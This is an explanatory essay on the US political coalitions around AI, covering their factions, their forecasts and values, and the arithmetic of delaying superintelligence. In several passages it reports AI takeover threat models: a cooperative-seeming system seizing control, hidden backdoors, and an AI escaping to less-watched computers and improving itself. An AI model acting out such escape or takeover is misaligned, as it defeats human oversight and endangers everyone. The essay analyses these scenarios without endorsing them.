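# Political coalitions around rapid AI progress and what each takes a good outcome to be

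## The groups and how to tell what each of them wants

Organised groups in the United States now compete to decide how fast artificial intelligence (AI) develops, who controls it and what it is for. They include the companies that build the most capable systems (chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), investors who want rapid development, social conservatives, teachers' unions, researchers who study discrimination by algorithms, and people who think AI may kill everyone. They fund candidates, write bills and lobby officials. They also disagree widely about what a good outcome would be, which someone who read only their policy demands could easily miss. Most of the published evidence about these groups is American and may be a poor guide to politics in Europe or China.

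### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article on automated arms production, but few people noticed it. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, Shane Legg proposed the phrase as a book title a few years later, in an email discussion among researchers. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and another participant, Eliezer Yudkowsky, became one of the best-known opponents of building AGI.

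Groups define AGI differently, and a group's definition often reflects its outlook. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) instead asked experts about AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. People who start from OpenAI's wording tend to ask next about jobs and ownership, while those who start from Field's tend to ask what happens when AI improves AI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the companies' definitions political instruments because the choice of definition affects what outsiders measure and which problems a company can put off.

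People still disagree about what counts as AGI, even as AI systems have become more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, test or threshold. Huxiu reported that when a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more a matter of mission. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) suggests that such arguments drag on because "intelligence" both describes a thing and praises it, so people can agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether it counts as intelligent.

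Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many people who expect it think AGI would quickly lead to it, because a system that can do AI research could help design its own successor.

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Developers train a modern model and then test it, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. A model that does well in the tests may still behave differently in a situation nobody tried. Developers can usually correct such a fault in an ordinary chatbot afterwards. Safety advocates, whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI, fear that a superintelligence would prevent them from correcting it. Kaste (2025), reporting for the public broadcaster NPR, described researchers who think the machine-learning methods behind ChatGPT have made alignment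 harder.

### How the groups formed

Some of the people who set out to build AGI and some of those who most want to stop it came from the same email list. *A double feature on the extropians* describes the Extropians of the 1990s as "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians"; transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. In posts from September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky took part, and at the time he strongly favored speed. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* quotes a declaration from about that time that reaching the singularity as fast as possible was "the Interim Meaning of Life".

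In 2001 Yudkowsky turned to working out how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. Even so, as Justen tells it, in 2010 he introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first large investment within weeks. Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI in 2015, partly so that Hassabis could not create an "AGI dictatorship". In 2021 seven senior OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders on safety. The old Extropians have ended up on opposite sides. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a recent debate between Yudkowsky and three veteran transhumanists, and its writer openly sides with the transhumanists.

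Money for safety work came largely from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members are longtermists, who give great moral weight to the very long-run future and see extinction as the worst possible loss. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was sceptical at first. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since put more than $530 million into it, by Justen's count.

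AI ethics research developed separately in the 2010s, out of work on fairness in universities and in the companies themselves. It gained momentum in 2016, when research revealed racial bias in facial recognition and prison-sentencing tools. Timnit Gebru, one of its leading figures, co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when a dispute over a paper on the flaws of large language models led to her departure. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

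ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought these circles into public view and open conflict. In March 2023 a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that month that the heads of the biggest AI companies had not signed. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recall that some of the most heartfelt criticism came from people already working on AI's social harms, who thought the letter dwelt on speculation and disregarded damage the industry was doing at the time. *Mind the Gap!* nevertheless cites broad support for the pause as common ground between the two communities. Accelerationists, who hold that faster AI development is good in itself or brings the most good, also attacked the letter. Their online movement, "e/acc" (effective accelerationism),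 had begun in late 2022, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen spread a milder version of its ideas.

The American right split over AI in 2025. The tech right, the investors, founders and officials allied with the Trump administration who favour rapid development and light regulation, wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating AI. Right populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley opposed the plan, as did Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July. Chronicles' *MAGA’s Transhumanist Tension* (2025) called the relationship between the two wings an "alliance of expedience". By August 2026, The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* described three camps: religious and populist sceptics, techno-optimists, and a large, persuadable middle that included most elected Republicans.

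### Coalition, ideology and vision

A coalition consists of people and organisations that act together on AI policy, whatever their reasons. Ninety-nine senators acted together in this way, though they plainly did not share a philosophy of AI. An ideology is a set of beliefs, which people may share without ever acting together. A vision is a picture of how AI should turn out, including the end its holders want, the outcome they most fear and who they think should decide. Commentators often call all three a "camp" or "side".

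Bannon and Sanders appeared together in September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington, to demand restrictions on AI, but they have little else in common. According to *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR by McQue (2026), Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and a complete break with China over AI. A treaty with China and a complete break with it are hard to combine in one policy, so the alliance may not outlast its first success.

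People can also share an ideology without forming a coalition. Yudkowsky and Anthropic's leaders agree on much, including that very powerful AI could arrive soon and end in disaster, but Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop building it and Anthropic is building it. The normal-technology school, which expects AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, has well-known ideas but hardly any coalition. Justen observes that nobody hosts conferences or lobbies to advance them.

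Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginaries", which is close to "vision", refers to shared pictures of a desirable future that institutions take up and act out in public. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) used the idea in *The Stories We Govern By* to compare three manifestos. They found that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, put survival first, Andreessen wanted growth and abundance, and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute wanted technology accountable to marginalised communities and the freedom to refuse harmful systems. The comparison is useful because it covers each author's hopes as well as their fears. But it uses only one text per group, so one investor's manifesto represents everyone who wants AI to go faster. It also leaves out populists on the left and right.

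### Comparing three maps

Several writers have tried to map the whole field, and their own positions matter. Gage (2026) sorts it into six factions in *The AI Factions*. Kate Gage is executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, which says it helps progressive organisations use new technology. A progressive venture fund helped to launch the institute, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Progressive Incubator Looks to ‘De-Risk’ New Tech for Campaigns*. McQue wrote as a journalist for NPR. Michel Justen works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and discloses that Coefficient Giving, a major player in the field, funds the center. In his guide, which began as a talk for new AI journalists, Justen looks for "tribes", meaning people with shared beliefs, a sense of fellowship and common institutions.

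| Who | Gage | McQue | Justen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI Safety | Effective altruists | AI safety, but at odds with its effective-altruist wing |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI Safety | Effective altruists | AI safety, where his company divides opinion |
| Accelerationists (e/acc) | No faction of their own | Overlap with a more nationalistic tech right | A tribe the tech right later absorbed |
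| Left-wing critics of the AI industry | Two factions, AI Ethics and AI Populists | AI ethics; Sanders appears as Bannon's partner | One camp, "Bluesky AI" |
| Normal-technology school | No faction of its own | A faction | Not a tribe |

McQue's oddest choice is to list Yudkowsky among the effective altruists. In McQue's scheme, effective altruists generally pay for safety research, while "safetyists" do the research and campaign in public, as Yudkowsky does. McQue also lists Amodei as an effective altruist, although he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence. In an earlier edition, Gage drew a line that matters more for policy, between MIRI "purists" who want to shut everything down and the circle around Coefficient Giving and Anthropic. Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) blurs that line by calling both Yudkowsky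 and Amodei "doomers" and placing OpenAI and Google in a cautious middle.

Gage's division is more informative about the left than Justen's. Gage defines the AI Populists by the question "who has power?", whereas the other factions start from what AI is. A left populist may be open to the technology and still object to the people who own it. Justen's picture of a left that despises AI products tends to obscure this. Gage's institute serves the progressive movement, so it has reason to study the left closely, and Justen's much longer history of the safety network may likewise partly reflect where Justen works.

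Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative policy group, appears on opposite sides in two sources. Gage calls it "pro-AI" and lists it as an ally of the tech right because of its election spending. The American Conservative quotes one of its advisers, Brad Littlejohn, as a sceptic who compares AI to a runaway train. Both accounts could be accurate if the group's money helps the tech right while its adviser wants a different outcome.

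Groupings based on data also depend heavily on whose posts the researchers choose to study. *AI discourse analyzed* had an AI model summarise the views in about 400,000 posts from some 740 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) and then group the accounts. It found five clusters, including "Open Source Democratizers" and "Paradigm Skeptics", but no populists of either kind.

### Four questions to ask of every group

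Labels are a weak guide partly because the groups share a vocabulary. "Safety", as Gage notes, can mean preventing extinction, preventing discrimination or protecting children, and on the tech right it can mean a pretext for rules that favour big companies. "Democratize AI" can mean releasing models free of regulation, or public ownership. Four plainer questions get further:

1. What end does the group want?
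2. What does it most fear?
3. Who does it think should decide?
4. What would it give up?

Answers to the first question often don't distinguish the groups, since almost everyone is for prosperity and against catastrophe. The fourth is harder to answer with a slogan. A halt advocate, who wants superintelligence prohibited, has to say how many years of medical progress are worth forgoing, because accelerationists argue that people would die as a result of delay. An accelerationist has to say how large a risk of disaster is tolerable. Groups that want the same rule may still differ on the third question, with one wanting Congress to write the rule and the other preferring to leave it to the companies' own experts.

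No group's answers will fit all of its members. Among unions, for example, the building trades want the construction work that data centres bring, while teachers' unions fund a campaign group that opposes the AI industry's candidates. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78% of them agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many also did not know specific safety concepts, so some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity more than conviction.

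Leaders also don't reliably speak for the people behind them. Humans First, an activist group, says it represents Trump's conservative base. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) cites sources familiar with the administration who said the group had no access or influence in the White House, but that doesn't show whether the base agrees with it. The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed AI company staff off the record to learn what they believe. Qureshi, introducing a conversation with Sun, reports that many researchers expect mass job losses, and that some are building the technology even though they think it might kill everyone. Such interviews are probably better evidence of private belief than a company's press release, though outsiders cannot check them.

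Public statements can also be strategic. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier argued in 2023 that the regulations Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were calling for would cost a lot to obey and so protect large companies from start-ups. Accelerationists now make much the same argument about safety advocates generally, and many accelerationists stand to profit from having no rules. A financial motive does not show that someone is insincere or wrong, but it does make statements that go against the speaker's own interests better evidence of belief. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His resignation is stronger evidence of real fear than a chief executive's call for regulation, though it does not show whether the fear is justified.

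## Whether the groups disagree about facts, forecasts or values

Suppose two senators disagree about a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, because one expects mass unemployment and the other doesn't. A few years of employment figures should bring them closer, or at least show which of them was wrong. Now suppose both expect mass unemployment, but one thinks a life of paid leisure would be good and the other thinks it would ruin people. Employment figures can't settle this disagreement, so the senators would have to compromise, or one would have to outvote the other.

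The conflict over AI includes disputes about facts and forecasts as well as disputes about values, and anyone who hopes to settle it needs to know how much of each there is. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) matches each kind of dispute with a remedy. Collecting data can resolve a dispute about present facts. Research can narrow a dispute about causes, and people can revise a forecast as events unfold. If two sides use a word differently, someone has to translate. Differences in values call for negotiation, or for recasting an argument in terms of what the other side already cares about.

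### Three doctrines about superintelligence

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts by what they expect to happen into three positions, which it calls dominance, extinction and replacement. It relies mostly on the experts' own essays, interviews and posts.

Believers in dominance expect someone to build superintelligence soon, in some forecasts between 2026 and 2029. Once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, they argue, the best existing system determines how fast the next one arrives, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader could then use that lead to develop drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. This would give it a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to disarm every rival easily and at little risk. All of this assumes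 that superintelligence will do what its operators want. Even then, whoever ran the system, or had hidden a backdoor in it, might be able to overthrow the winning state's government.

People who expect extinction accept most of this account of speed and power, but they reject the assumption that AI will obey. They think developers are not on course to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, and that afterwards it would be too late. Some imagine a sudden takeover by a system that had seemed cooperative, and others a gradual handover in which companies and armies delegate more and more decisions because they fear falling behind less hesitant competitors. Amadori and colleagues admit that the "extinction" label is a little loose, because the doctrine also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power over their future.

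Believers in replacement expect AI to take over some or most human work without overturning the economy or the system of separate states. In their forecast, no country disarms all the others, humanity survives, and people keep a place in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. They agree on little else. Some think workers will do better versions of their current jobs, while others expect nearly universal unemployment. Many also expect slower progress because they think AGI needs scientific breakthroughs, not just larger versions of current models.

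The dominance and extinction views differ on whether people can control superintelligence. But according to Amadori and colleagues, virtually everyone who thinks superintelligence is feasible soon agrees that people could not control one built before researchers had solved alignment. Believers in dominance expect a reliable solution to arrive in time, so the disagreement is over a forecast about research, and experts' confidence varies enormously. In a list of personal estimates that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the chance of extinction from uncontrolled superintelligence at zero, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 50% and Yudkowsky above 95%. Dan Hendrycks, who drafted an AI safety bill, went from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. People do change their minds on this question, but such a large change also suggests that the evidence doesn't determine the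 number very precisely.

Different forecasts are enough to cause serious conflict, even between governments that want exactly the same things for their citizens. A government that believed in dominance might take extreme measures to stop a rival's AI programme, and if the rival believed in replacement, it would see those measures as an unprovoked attack on an ordinary industry.

Amadori and Andrea Miotti work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and Behrens and Gabriel Alfour work at Conjecture, a company concerned with the same risk. Their scheme is roughly what one would expect from people whose main concern is controlling superintelligence. The replacement doctrine includes nearly everyone who doubts that AI will transform the world, so Andreessen, who expects a boom, shares it with Gary Marcus, a scientist who distrusts the big technology companies.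 Some people don't fit a single doctrine. Amadori and colleagues cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the idea that a small lead in AI could become insurmountable, list his 10–25% estimate of catastrophe (which includes deliberate misuse), and treat one of his essays as a model of the replacement view. They acknowledge that many experts hedge in this way.

A more basic limitation for separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about values is that all three doctrines are predictions. People sorted by their predictions will differ in their predictions, whether or not they also want different things.

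### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues looked for values as well as predictions. Their material was the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews, typically two or three hours long, in which researchers, executives and other public figures talk at length about AI. They covered episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. They treated each opinion about AI as the conclusion of an argument and sorted the premises into five kinds:

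- **Factual:** what is or was the case, such as that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely.
- **Forecast:** what will happen, such as that AI will make many jobs go away.
- **Causal:** what leads to what, such as that automation produces gaps in wealth.
- **Definitional:** what a word covers, such as that true connection requires being deeply understood.
- **Evaluative:** what is good or bad, such as that moving people into better jobs is desirable.

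The researchers had two language models separately summarise what each guest said about AI and then extract the conclusions, the premises and the links between them. A third model compared the results and settled the final version. The models also filled in premises that a guest had left unstated but that the argument needed. This produced 1,943 conclusions, and a typical argument had five premises. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. However, they worked from the models' summaries, so they were unlikely to notice anything the summaries had lost.

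For three topics, the models then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and checked whether the same person could hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a "root" if it did not depend on another clash. The table shows how often the pairs really disagreed and what kinds of root the disagreements had on average.

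| | Extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs in real disagreement | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Roots about causes | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Roots about forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Roots about present or past facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Roots about values | 11% | 7% | 30% |
| Roots about definitions | 4% | Under 1% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists about jobs mostly don't contradict each other. An optimist may say that AI will create new kinds of work and a pessimist that truck drivers will suffer, and both can be right. But when people disagree about extinction, one side usually has to be wrong.

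The disputes about extinction and jobs are mainly about causes and forecasts. Values matter less in them than the speakers' arguments suggest. In the extinction debate, values make up about 17% of the premises but only 11% of the roots of the disagreement. In the relationships debate, which is largely about AI companions, values and definitions together account for about 40% of the roots. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that 80% of its conversations made users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute that figure in his argument, but he values real human company more, and better measurements of loneliness would not obviously change that.

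Values appear to matter more in arguments about companionship than in arguments about extinction, but the evidence is only suggestive. The relationships debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and the extra weight of values and definitions there was not statistically significant. Causes were still the largest source of disagreement in that debate, so the evidence does not show that it is mainly about values.

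### LeCun against Yampolskiy

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Fridman that the catastrophic risks of AI were overstated and manageable. He expected superintelligence to arrive gradually, with engineers first building something as smart as a cat and adding guardrails as they worked upwards. He argued that people have no good reason to give machines a drive to dominate, and that if some systems go rogue, others can fight them. He compared the process to the development of the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining designs over decades, not by discovering a general theory of safety.

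Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such control would require writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, even as it rewrote itself and malicious people interfered with it. A single failure could end that control, and humanity would get no second chance.

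Koçak and colleagues identify seven clashes between these arguments and trace them to three underlying questions. The first is a forecast of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. The second is a causal question about whether well-behaved systems could contain a rogue one, allowing people to recover from the failure. The third is whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology is any guide to a danger that allows no second attempt. They conclude that the two men do not differ over values, since both treat extinction as unacceptable, and that their remaining disagreements are "specific, researchable questions".

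This seems too simple. Neither extracted argument contains an evaluative premise, so the shared values are the researchers' own (very plausible) interpretation. The two conclusions also set different standards. LeCun says people can manage the risk, while Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee safety forever. Passengers accept flying without such a guarantee, even though jets occasionally crash. Someone could believe that gradual engineering will make AI roughly as safe as aviation and that no guarantee is possible, but they would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking. That depends on how much risk of extinction they would accept in return for the benefits, and two people who both dread extinction could decide differently.

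Some of the underlying disagreements would also be hard to research. Engineers can study whether capabilities have grown gradually so far, but testing whether humanity could recover from a rogue superintelligence would be reckless if Yampolskiy were right.

### Altman against Dalio

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Ray Dalio, the founder of a hedge fund, disagree as much about causes as about values. They appeared on the podcast more than 300 episodes apart and were not answering each other. Both expected automation to eliminate jobs, and Dalio granted that it was beneficial on average. Altman argued that every technological revolution destroys some jobs, improves others and creates new ones, and that AI will make society much richer. Dalio argued that automation widens gaps in wealth, opportunity and education, and that governments should treat it as an emergency.

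Altman and Dalio differ on two causal questions, whether the gains will spread or concentrate and whether displaced workers will recover without help from policy. Data on wages, wealth and re-employment could narrow both differences. They also differ on two questions of value. Altman treats the move to better jobs and more creative work as desirable, whereas in Dalio's argument the resulting inequality and polarisation are serious harms. Dalio's argument also implies that a change can demand urgent action because it hurts many people, even if the average person gains. Even if Altman and Dalio knew exactly how many people would lose and how much, they might still disagree about what the winners owed the losers.

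Dalio stated neither of the values behind this half of the disagreement. Three language models inferred both. If they had recorded only what Dalio said, the dispute would have looked almost entirely causal. This is a strength of the method, because it can pick up values that a plain reading would miss. But it also means that a main example of a value dispute depends on the models' inferences about what Dalio believes.

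### Values that speakers leave unstated

Across all the podcast arguments, speakers left 42.5% of evaluative premises unstated, a higher share than for any other kind of premise, but only about 5% of forecasts. Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that they have mistaken silence for agreement. They reply that their models recover the missing values, and that an earlier project, in which opposing experts argued with one another for months, also traced the disagreement to causal models and forecasts. The second reply is stronger, because people who argue for months have many chances to notice that they want different things. The first is open to doubt, because a model that has to make an argument coherent may well supply the most ordinary value that fits, and ordinary values are the ones opponents are most likely to share.

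Podcast guests also speak for themselves, unlike coalitions, and don't have to agree on demands with anyone. The show leans towards scientific and technical argument, whereas a union or a campaign group has to decide whose losses matter most and what it would trade away, which quickly raises questions of value. The choice of topics may have mattered too. Koçak and colleagues chose topics with substantial groups on both sides for the paired comparison. They did not run it on regulation, which came up in 157 conclusions, or on the concentration of corporate and state power, which came up in 138, more than the 120 about jobs. Opinion on concentrated power was lopsided, with 101 pessimistic conclusions and 25 optimistic ones. But on both omitted topics, guests would have had to say who ought to decide, which is a question of value as much as of fact.

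Evidence can settle a dispute over forecasts only if both sides accept it as evidence. Andreessen told Fridman that arguments that AI will cause human extinction make no testable predictions and are closer to religion than to science. He wanted extraordinary proof for an extraordinary claim. Yudkowsky described a specific sequence in which an AI system finds security holes, escapes to computers that people watch less closely, and improves itself until it can kill everyone. On his account, the decisive proof would be the escape itself, and by then it would be too late for the proof to be useful.

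Some shorter-range forecasts can already be checked. In the summer and autumn of 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. In a companion post, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports that participants, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. That counts against the slow progress that many believers in replacement expect, but it is little evidence about whether developers can control superintelligence. The views of the experts who argued for months converged only slightly.

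Beliefs about control may also follow from a more general view of what AI is. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. People kept returning to whether AI does what its designers specify or develops abilities nobody planned, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. Koçak and colleagues also treat the first of these questions as central to the extinction debate. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will naturally forecast that its owners will stay in charge. One surprising test result is unlikely to overturn such a general view, which may partly explain why long arguments about forecasts change so few minds.

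### What the manifestos want

The three manifestos that Oldenburg and Papyshev compared give a stronger impression of conflict over values, partly because people write manifestos to say what they want. The texts differ on what future to hope for and who should hold power. MIRI wants governments to agree on an international "off switch" for superintelligence, which would give experts and central institutions a great deal of authority. Andreessen trusts markets and "builders" and sees regulators as obstacles. DAIR, Gebru's institute, wants the communities that technology affects to help choose research questions, do the research and publish it, and to be paid for this work. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that these are "deeply conflicting visions of society itself".

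They also argue that all three texts are deterministic, meaning that each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its author's remedy. This is somewhat unfair to MIRI and DAIR. Warning that a disaster will follow unless people act is not fatalism, and DAIR insists that people can refuse to build a harmful system. But the criticism shows how closely the manifestos tie their forecasts to their values. Andreessen's statement that "everything good is downstream of growth" is a causal claim, though it sounds like a creed. An economist could test parts of it by checking whether the gains from growth reach poor people when governments do not redistribute them.

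Evidence about whether developers can control superintelligence could end some conflicts between the groups that rest on forecasts, while leaving those that rest on values much as they are. If researchers proved that developers could reliably control it, MIRI would lose its main reason for wanting a halt, since it accepts that aligned AI could do great good. DAIR would keep almost all of its objections, because it would still ask who controlled the system and whether the people affected had any say. If researchers proved that developers could not reliably control it, MIRI and DAIR might both want to refuse the technology, though for different reasons, and Andreessen would have to defend growth against a danger that his manifesto dismisses.

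Evidence may also become less persuasive with time. Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes now about forecasts and causes could become conflicts of identity. If that happens, people who have spent years campaigning against each other may find it hard to accept a result that favours the other side.

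## Abundance through rapid development

Accelerationists and the tech right want AI to cure diseases, make energy and goods cheap, and raise living standards everywhere. They expect companies competing in free markets to deliver this sooner than any government plan would.

Marc Andreessen set out this vision in two 2023 essays. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in June, he argued that human intelligence lies behind nearly every improvement in human life, so machines that add to it should improve nearly everything. Carrigan (2024), in *Marc Andreessen’s vision of the digital daemon*, quotes a passage whose examples range from curing all diseases to interstellar travel. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October. Oldenburg and Papyshev read it as an argument that intelligence, energy and abundance reinforce one another until scarcity ends, and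 that markets are "how we take care of people we don't know".

They most fear stagnation, or a government or cartel that controls AI in the name of safety. Andreessen says Biden administration officials told him not to fund AI start-ups, because the field would belong to two or three big companies working closely with the government. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeats the story, which rests on Andreessen's own account. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world* summarises his remedy as companies of every size building as aggressively as they can and open-source AI spreading without barriers. The tech right also wants to beat China, and some accelerationists add a cosmic philosophy, but the case for abundance doesn't depend on either.

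Supporters of rapid development generally argue that technology has made people far better off and that AI should continue the trend, so people will die because of delays. They also argue that the dangers are exaggerated or that people can fix them as they appear, and that rules meant to prevent them would mainly protect today's leading companies.

### The record of technology

Andreessen says living standards have risen about 10,000-fold over the last 4,000 years. Income can't have risen that much. If a subsistence farmer lived on the equivalent of a dollar a day, the average person today would have to live on $10,000 a day. The argument doesn't depend on the number, though, since people plainly live longer and more comfortably than their ancestors did.

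A better objection is that the record includes a great deal of regulation. Airliners and medicines became safe partly because governments made companies test them. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI "czar" until March 2026 and now chairs the president's science council, draws the opposite lesson from US aviation and drug regulators. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him complaining that they take years to approve new products. Even if he is right about the delays, he may be wrong about what would have happened without these regulators.

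Andreessen concedes that many technologies have done harm, often the same ones that did great good. People survived all of them, but Yampolskiy's point that humanity would get no second chance applies here too. Past progress is good evidence that AI will bring large benefits, but weak evidence that it can't bring a new kind of disaster.

### What a year of delay costs

Andreessen's manifesto describes deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been slowed, as "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. It also asked about the lives that AI might end.

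About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent all such deaths, so that delaying it by a year leads to 60 million more. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, and 60 million is about 0.7% of that. A one-year delay would therefore save more lives than it loses, on average, only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 5% to below 4.3%.

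The break-even point changes a lot under other assumptions. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumption that extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, roughly eight centuries of births at today's rate, and that each counts as much as a life now.

| Assumption | Lives lost to a year's delay | Lives lost to extinction | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
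| AI prevents every death | 60 million | 8.2 billion | 0.73 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 8.2 billion | 0.073 points |
| AI prevents every death, and future people count | 60 million | 108.2 billion | 0.055 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths, and future people count | 6 million | 108.2 billion | 0.0055 points |

A guess as low as a tenth is reasonable. Many people die of treatable conditions because the treatment never reaches them, and better science alone wouldn't change that. A pause that covered only the most powerful general systems could also let work on specialised medical AI continue. Slow clinical trials are a weaker reason for a low figure. If trials take ten years either way, starting them a year later still delays the cures by a year, and people die who would otherwise have been saved.

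Even the highest threshold in the table looks small, but a delay is worthwhile only if it reduces extinction risk by that much. Suppose a year of safety research removes a tenth of the extinction risk. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if the risk is above about 7%, or above about 0.7% if AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths. Geoffrey Hinton, who estimates the risk at 50%, should want to wait under either assumption. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia says the chance of an AI doomsday is 0%, so he should not want to wait at all. Pointing to the lives lost through delay therefore can't settle the argument about danger, because the strength of that point depends on how dangerous AI is.

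### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the delay argument in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without superintelligence everyone now alive can expect to die too.

In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. With superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%.

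This number depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. The model also compares launching now with never launching, whereas many people who favor a slowdown want a later, safer launch.

Bostrom therefore asks how long to wait, given that safety research reduces the risk while people keep dying. Launching as soon as possible is usually best if the initial risk is low. A higher initial risk justifies waiting, but typically for less than ten years. Very slow safety research can also favour an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk only a little. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, since centuries of extra life are worth less to them. This can reverse, however, if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

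Bostrom's timing models overstate the harm of short delays because they use a constant risk of death before launch. A life expectancy of 40 years implies a risk of 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide, more than three times the real number. Suppose extinction risk starts at 50%, research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and the aim is for as many people now alive as possible to survive the launch. The best wait is then about nine years at Bostrom's death rate and about nineteen at today's actual rate. The right answer probably lies in between, because the people waiting would grow older and die at a faster rate.

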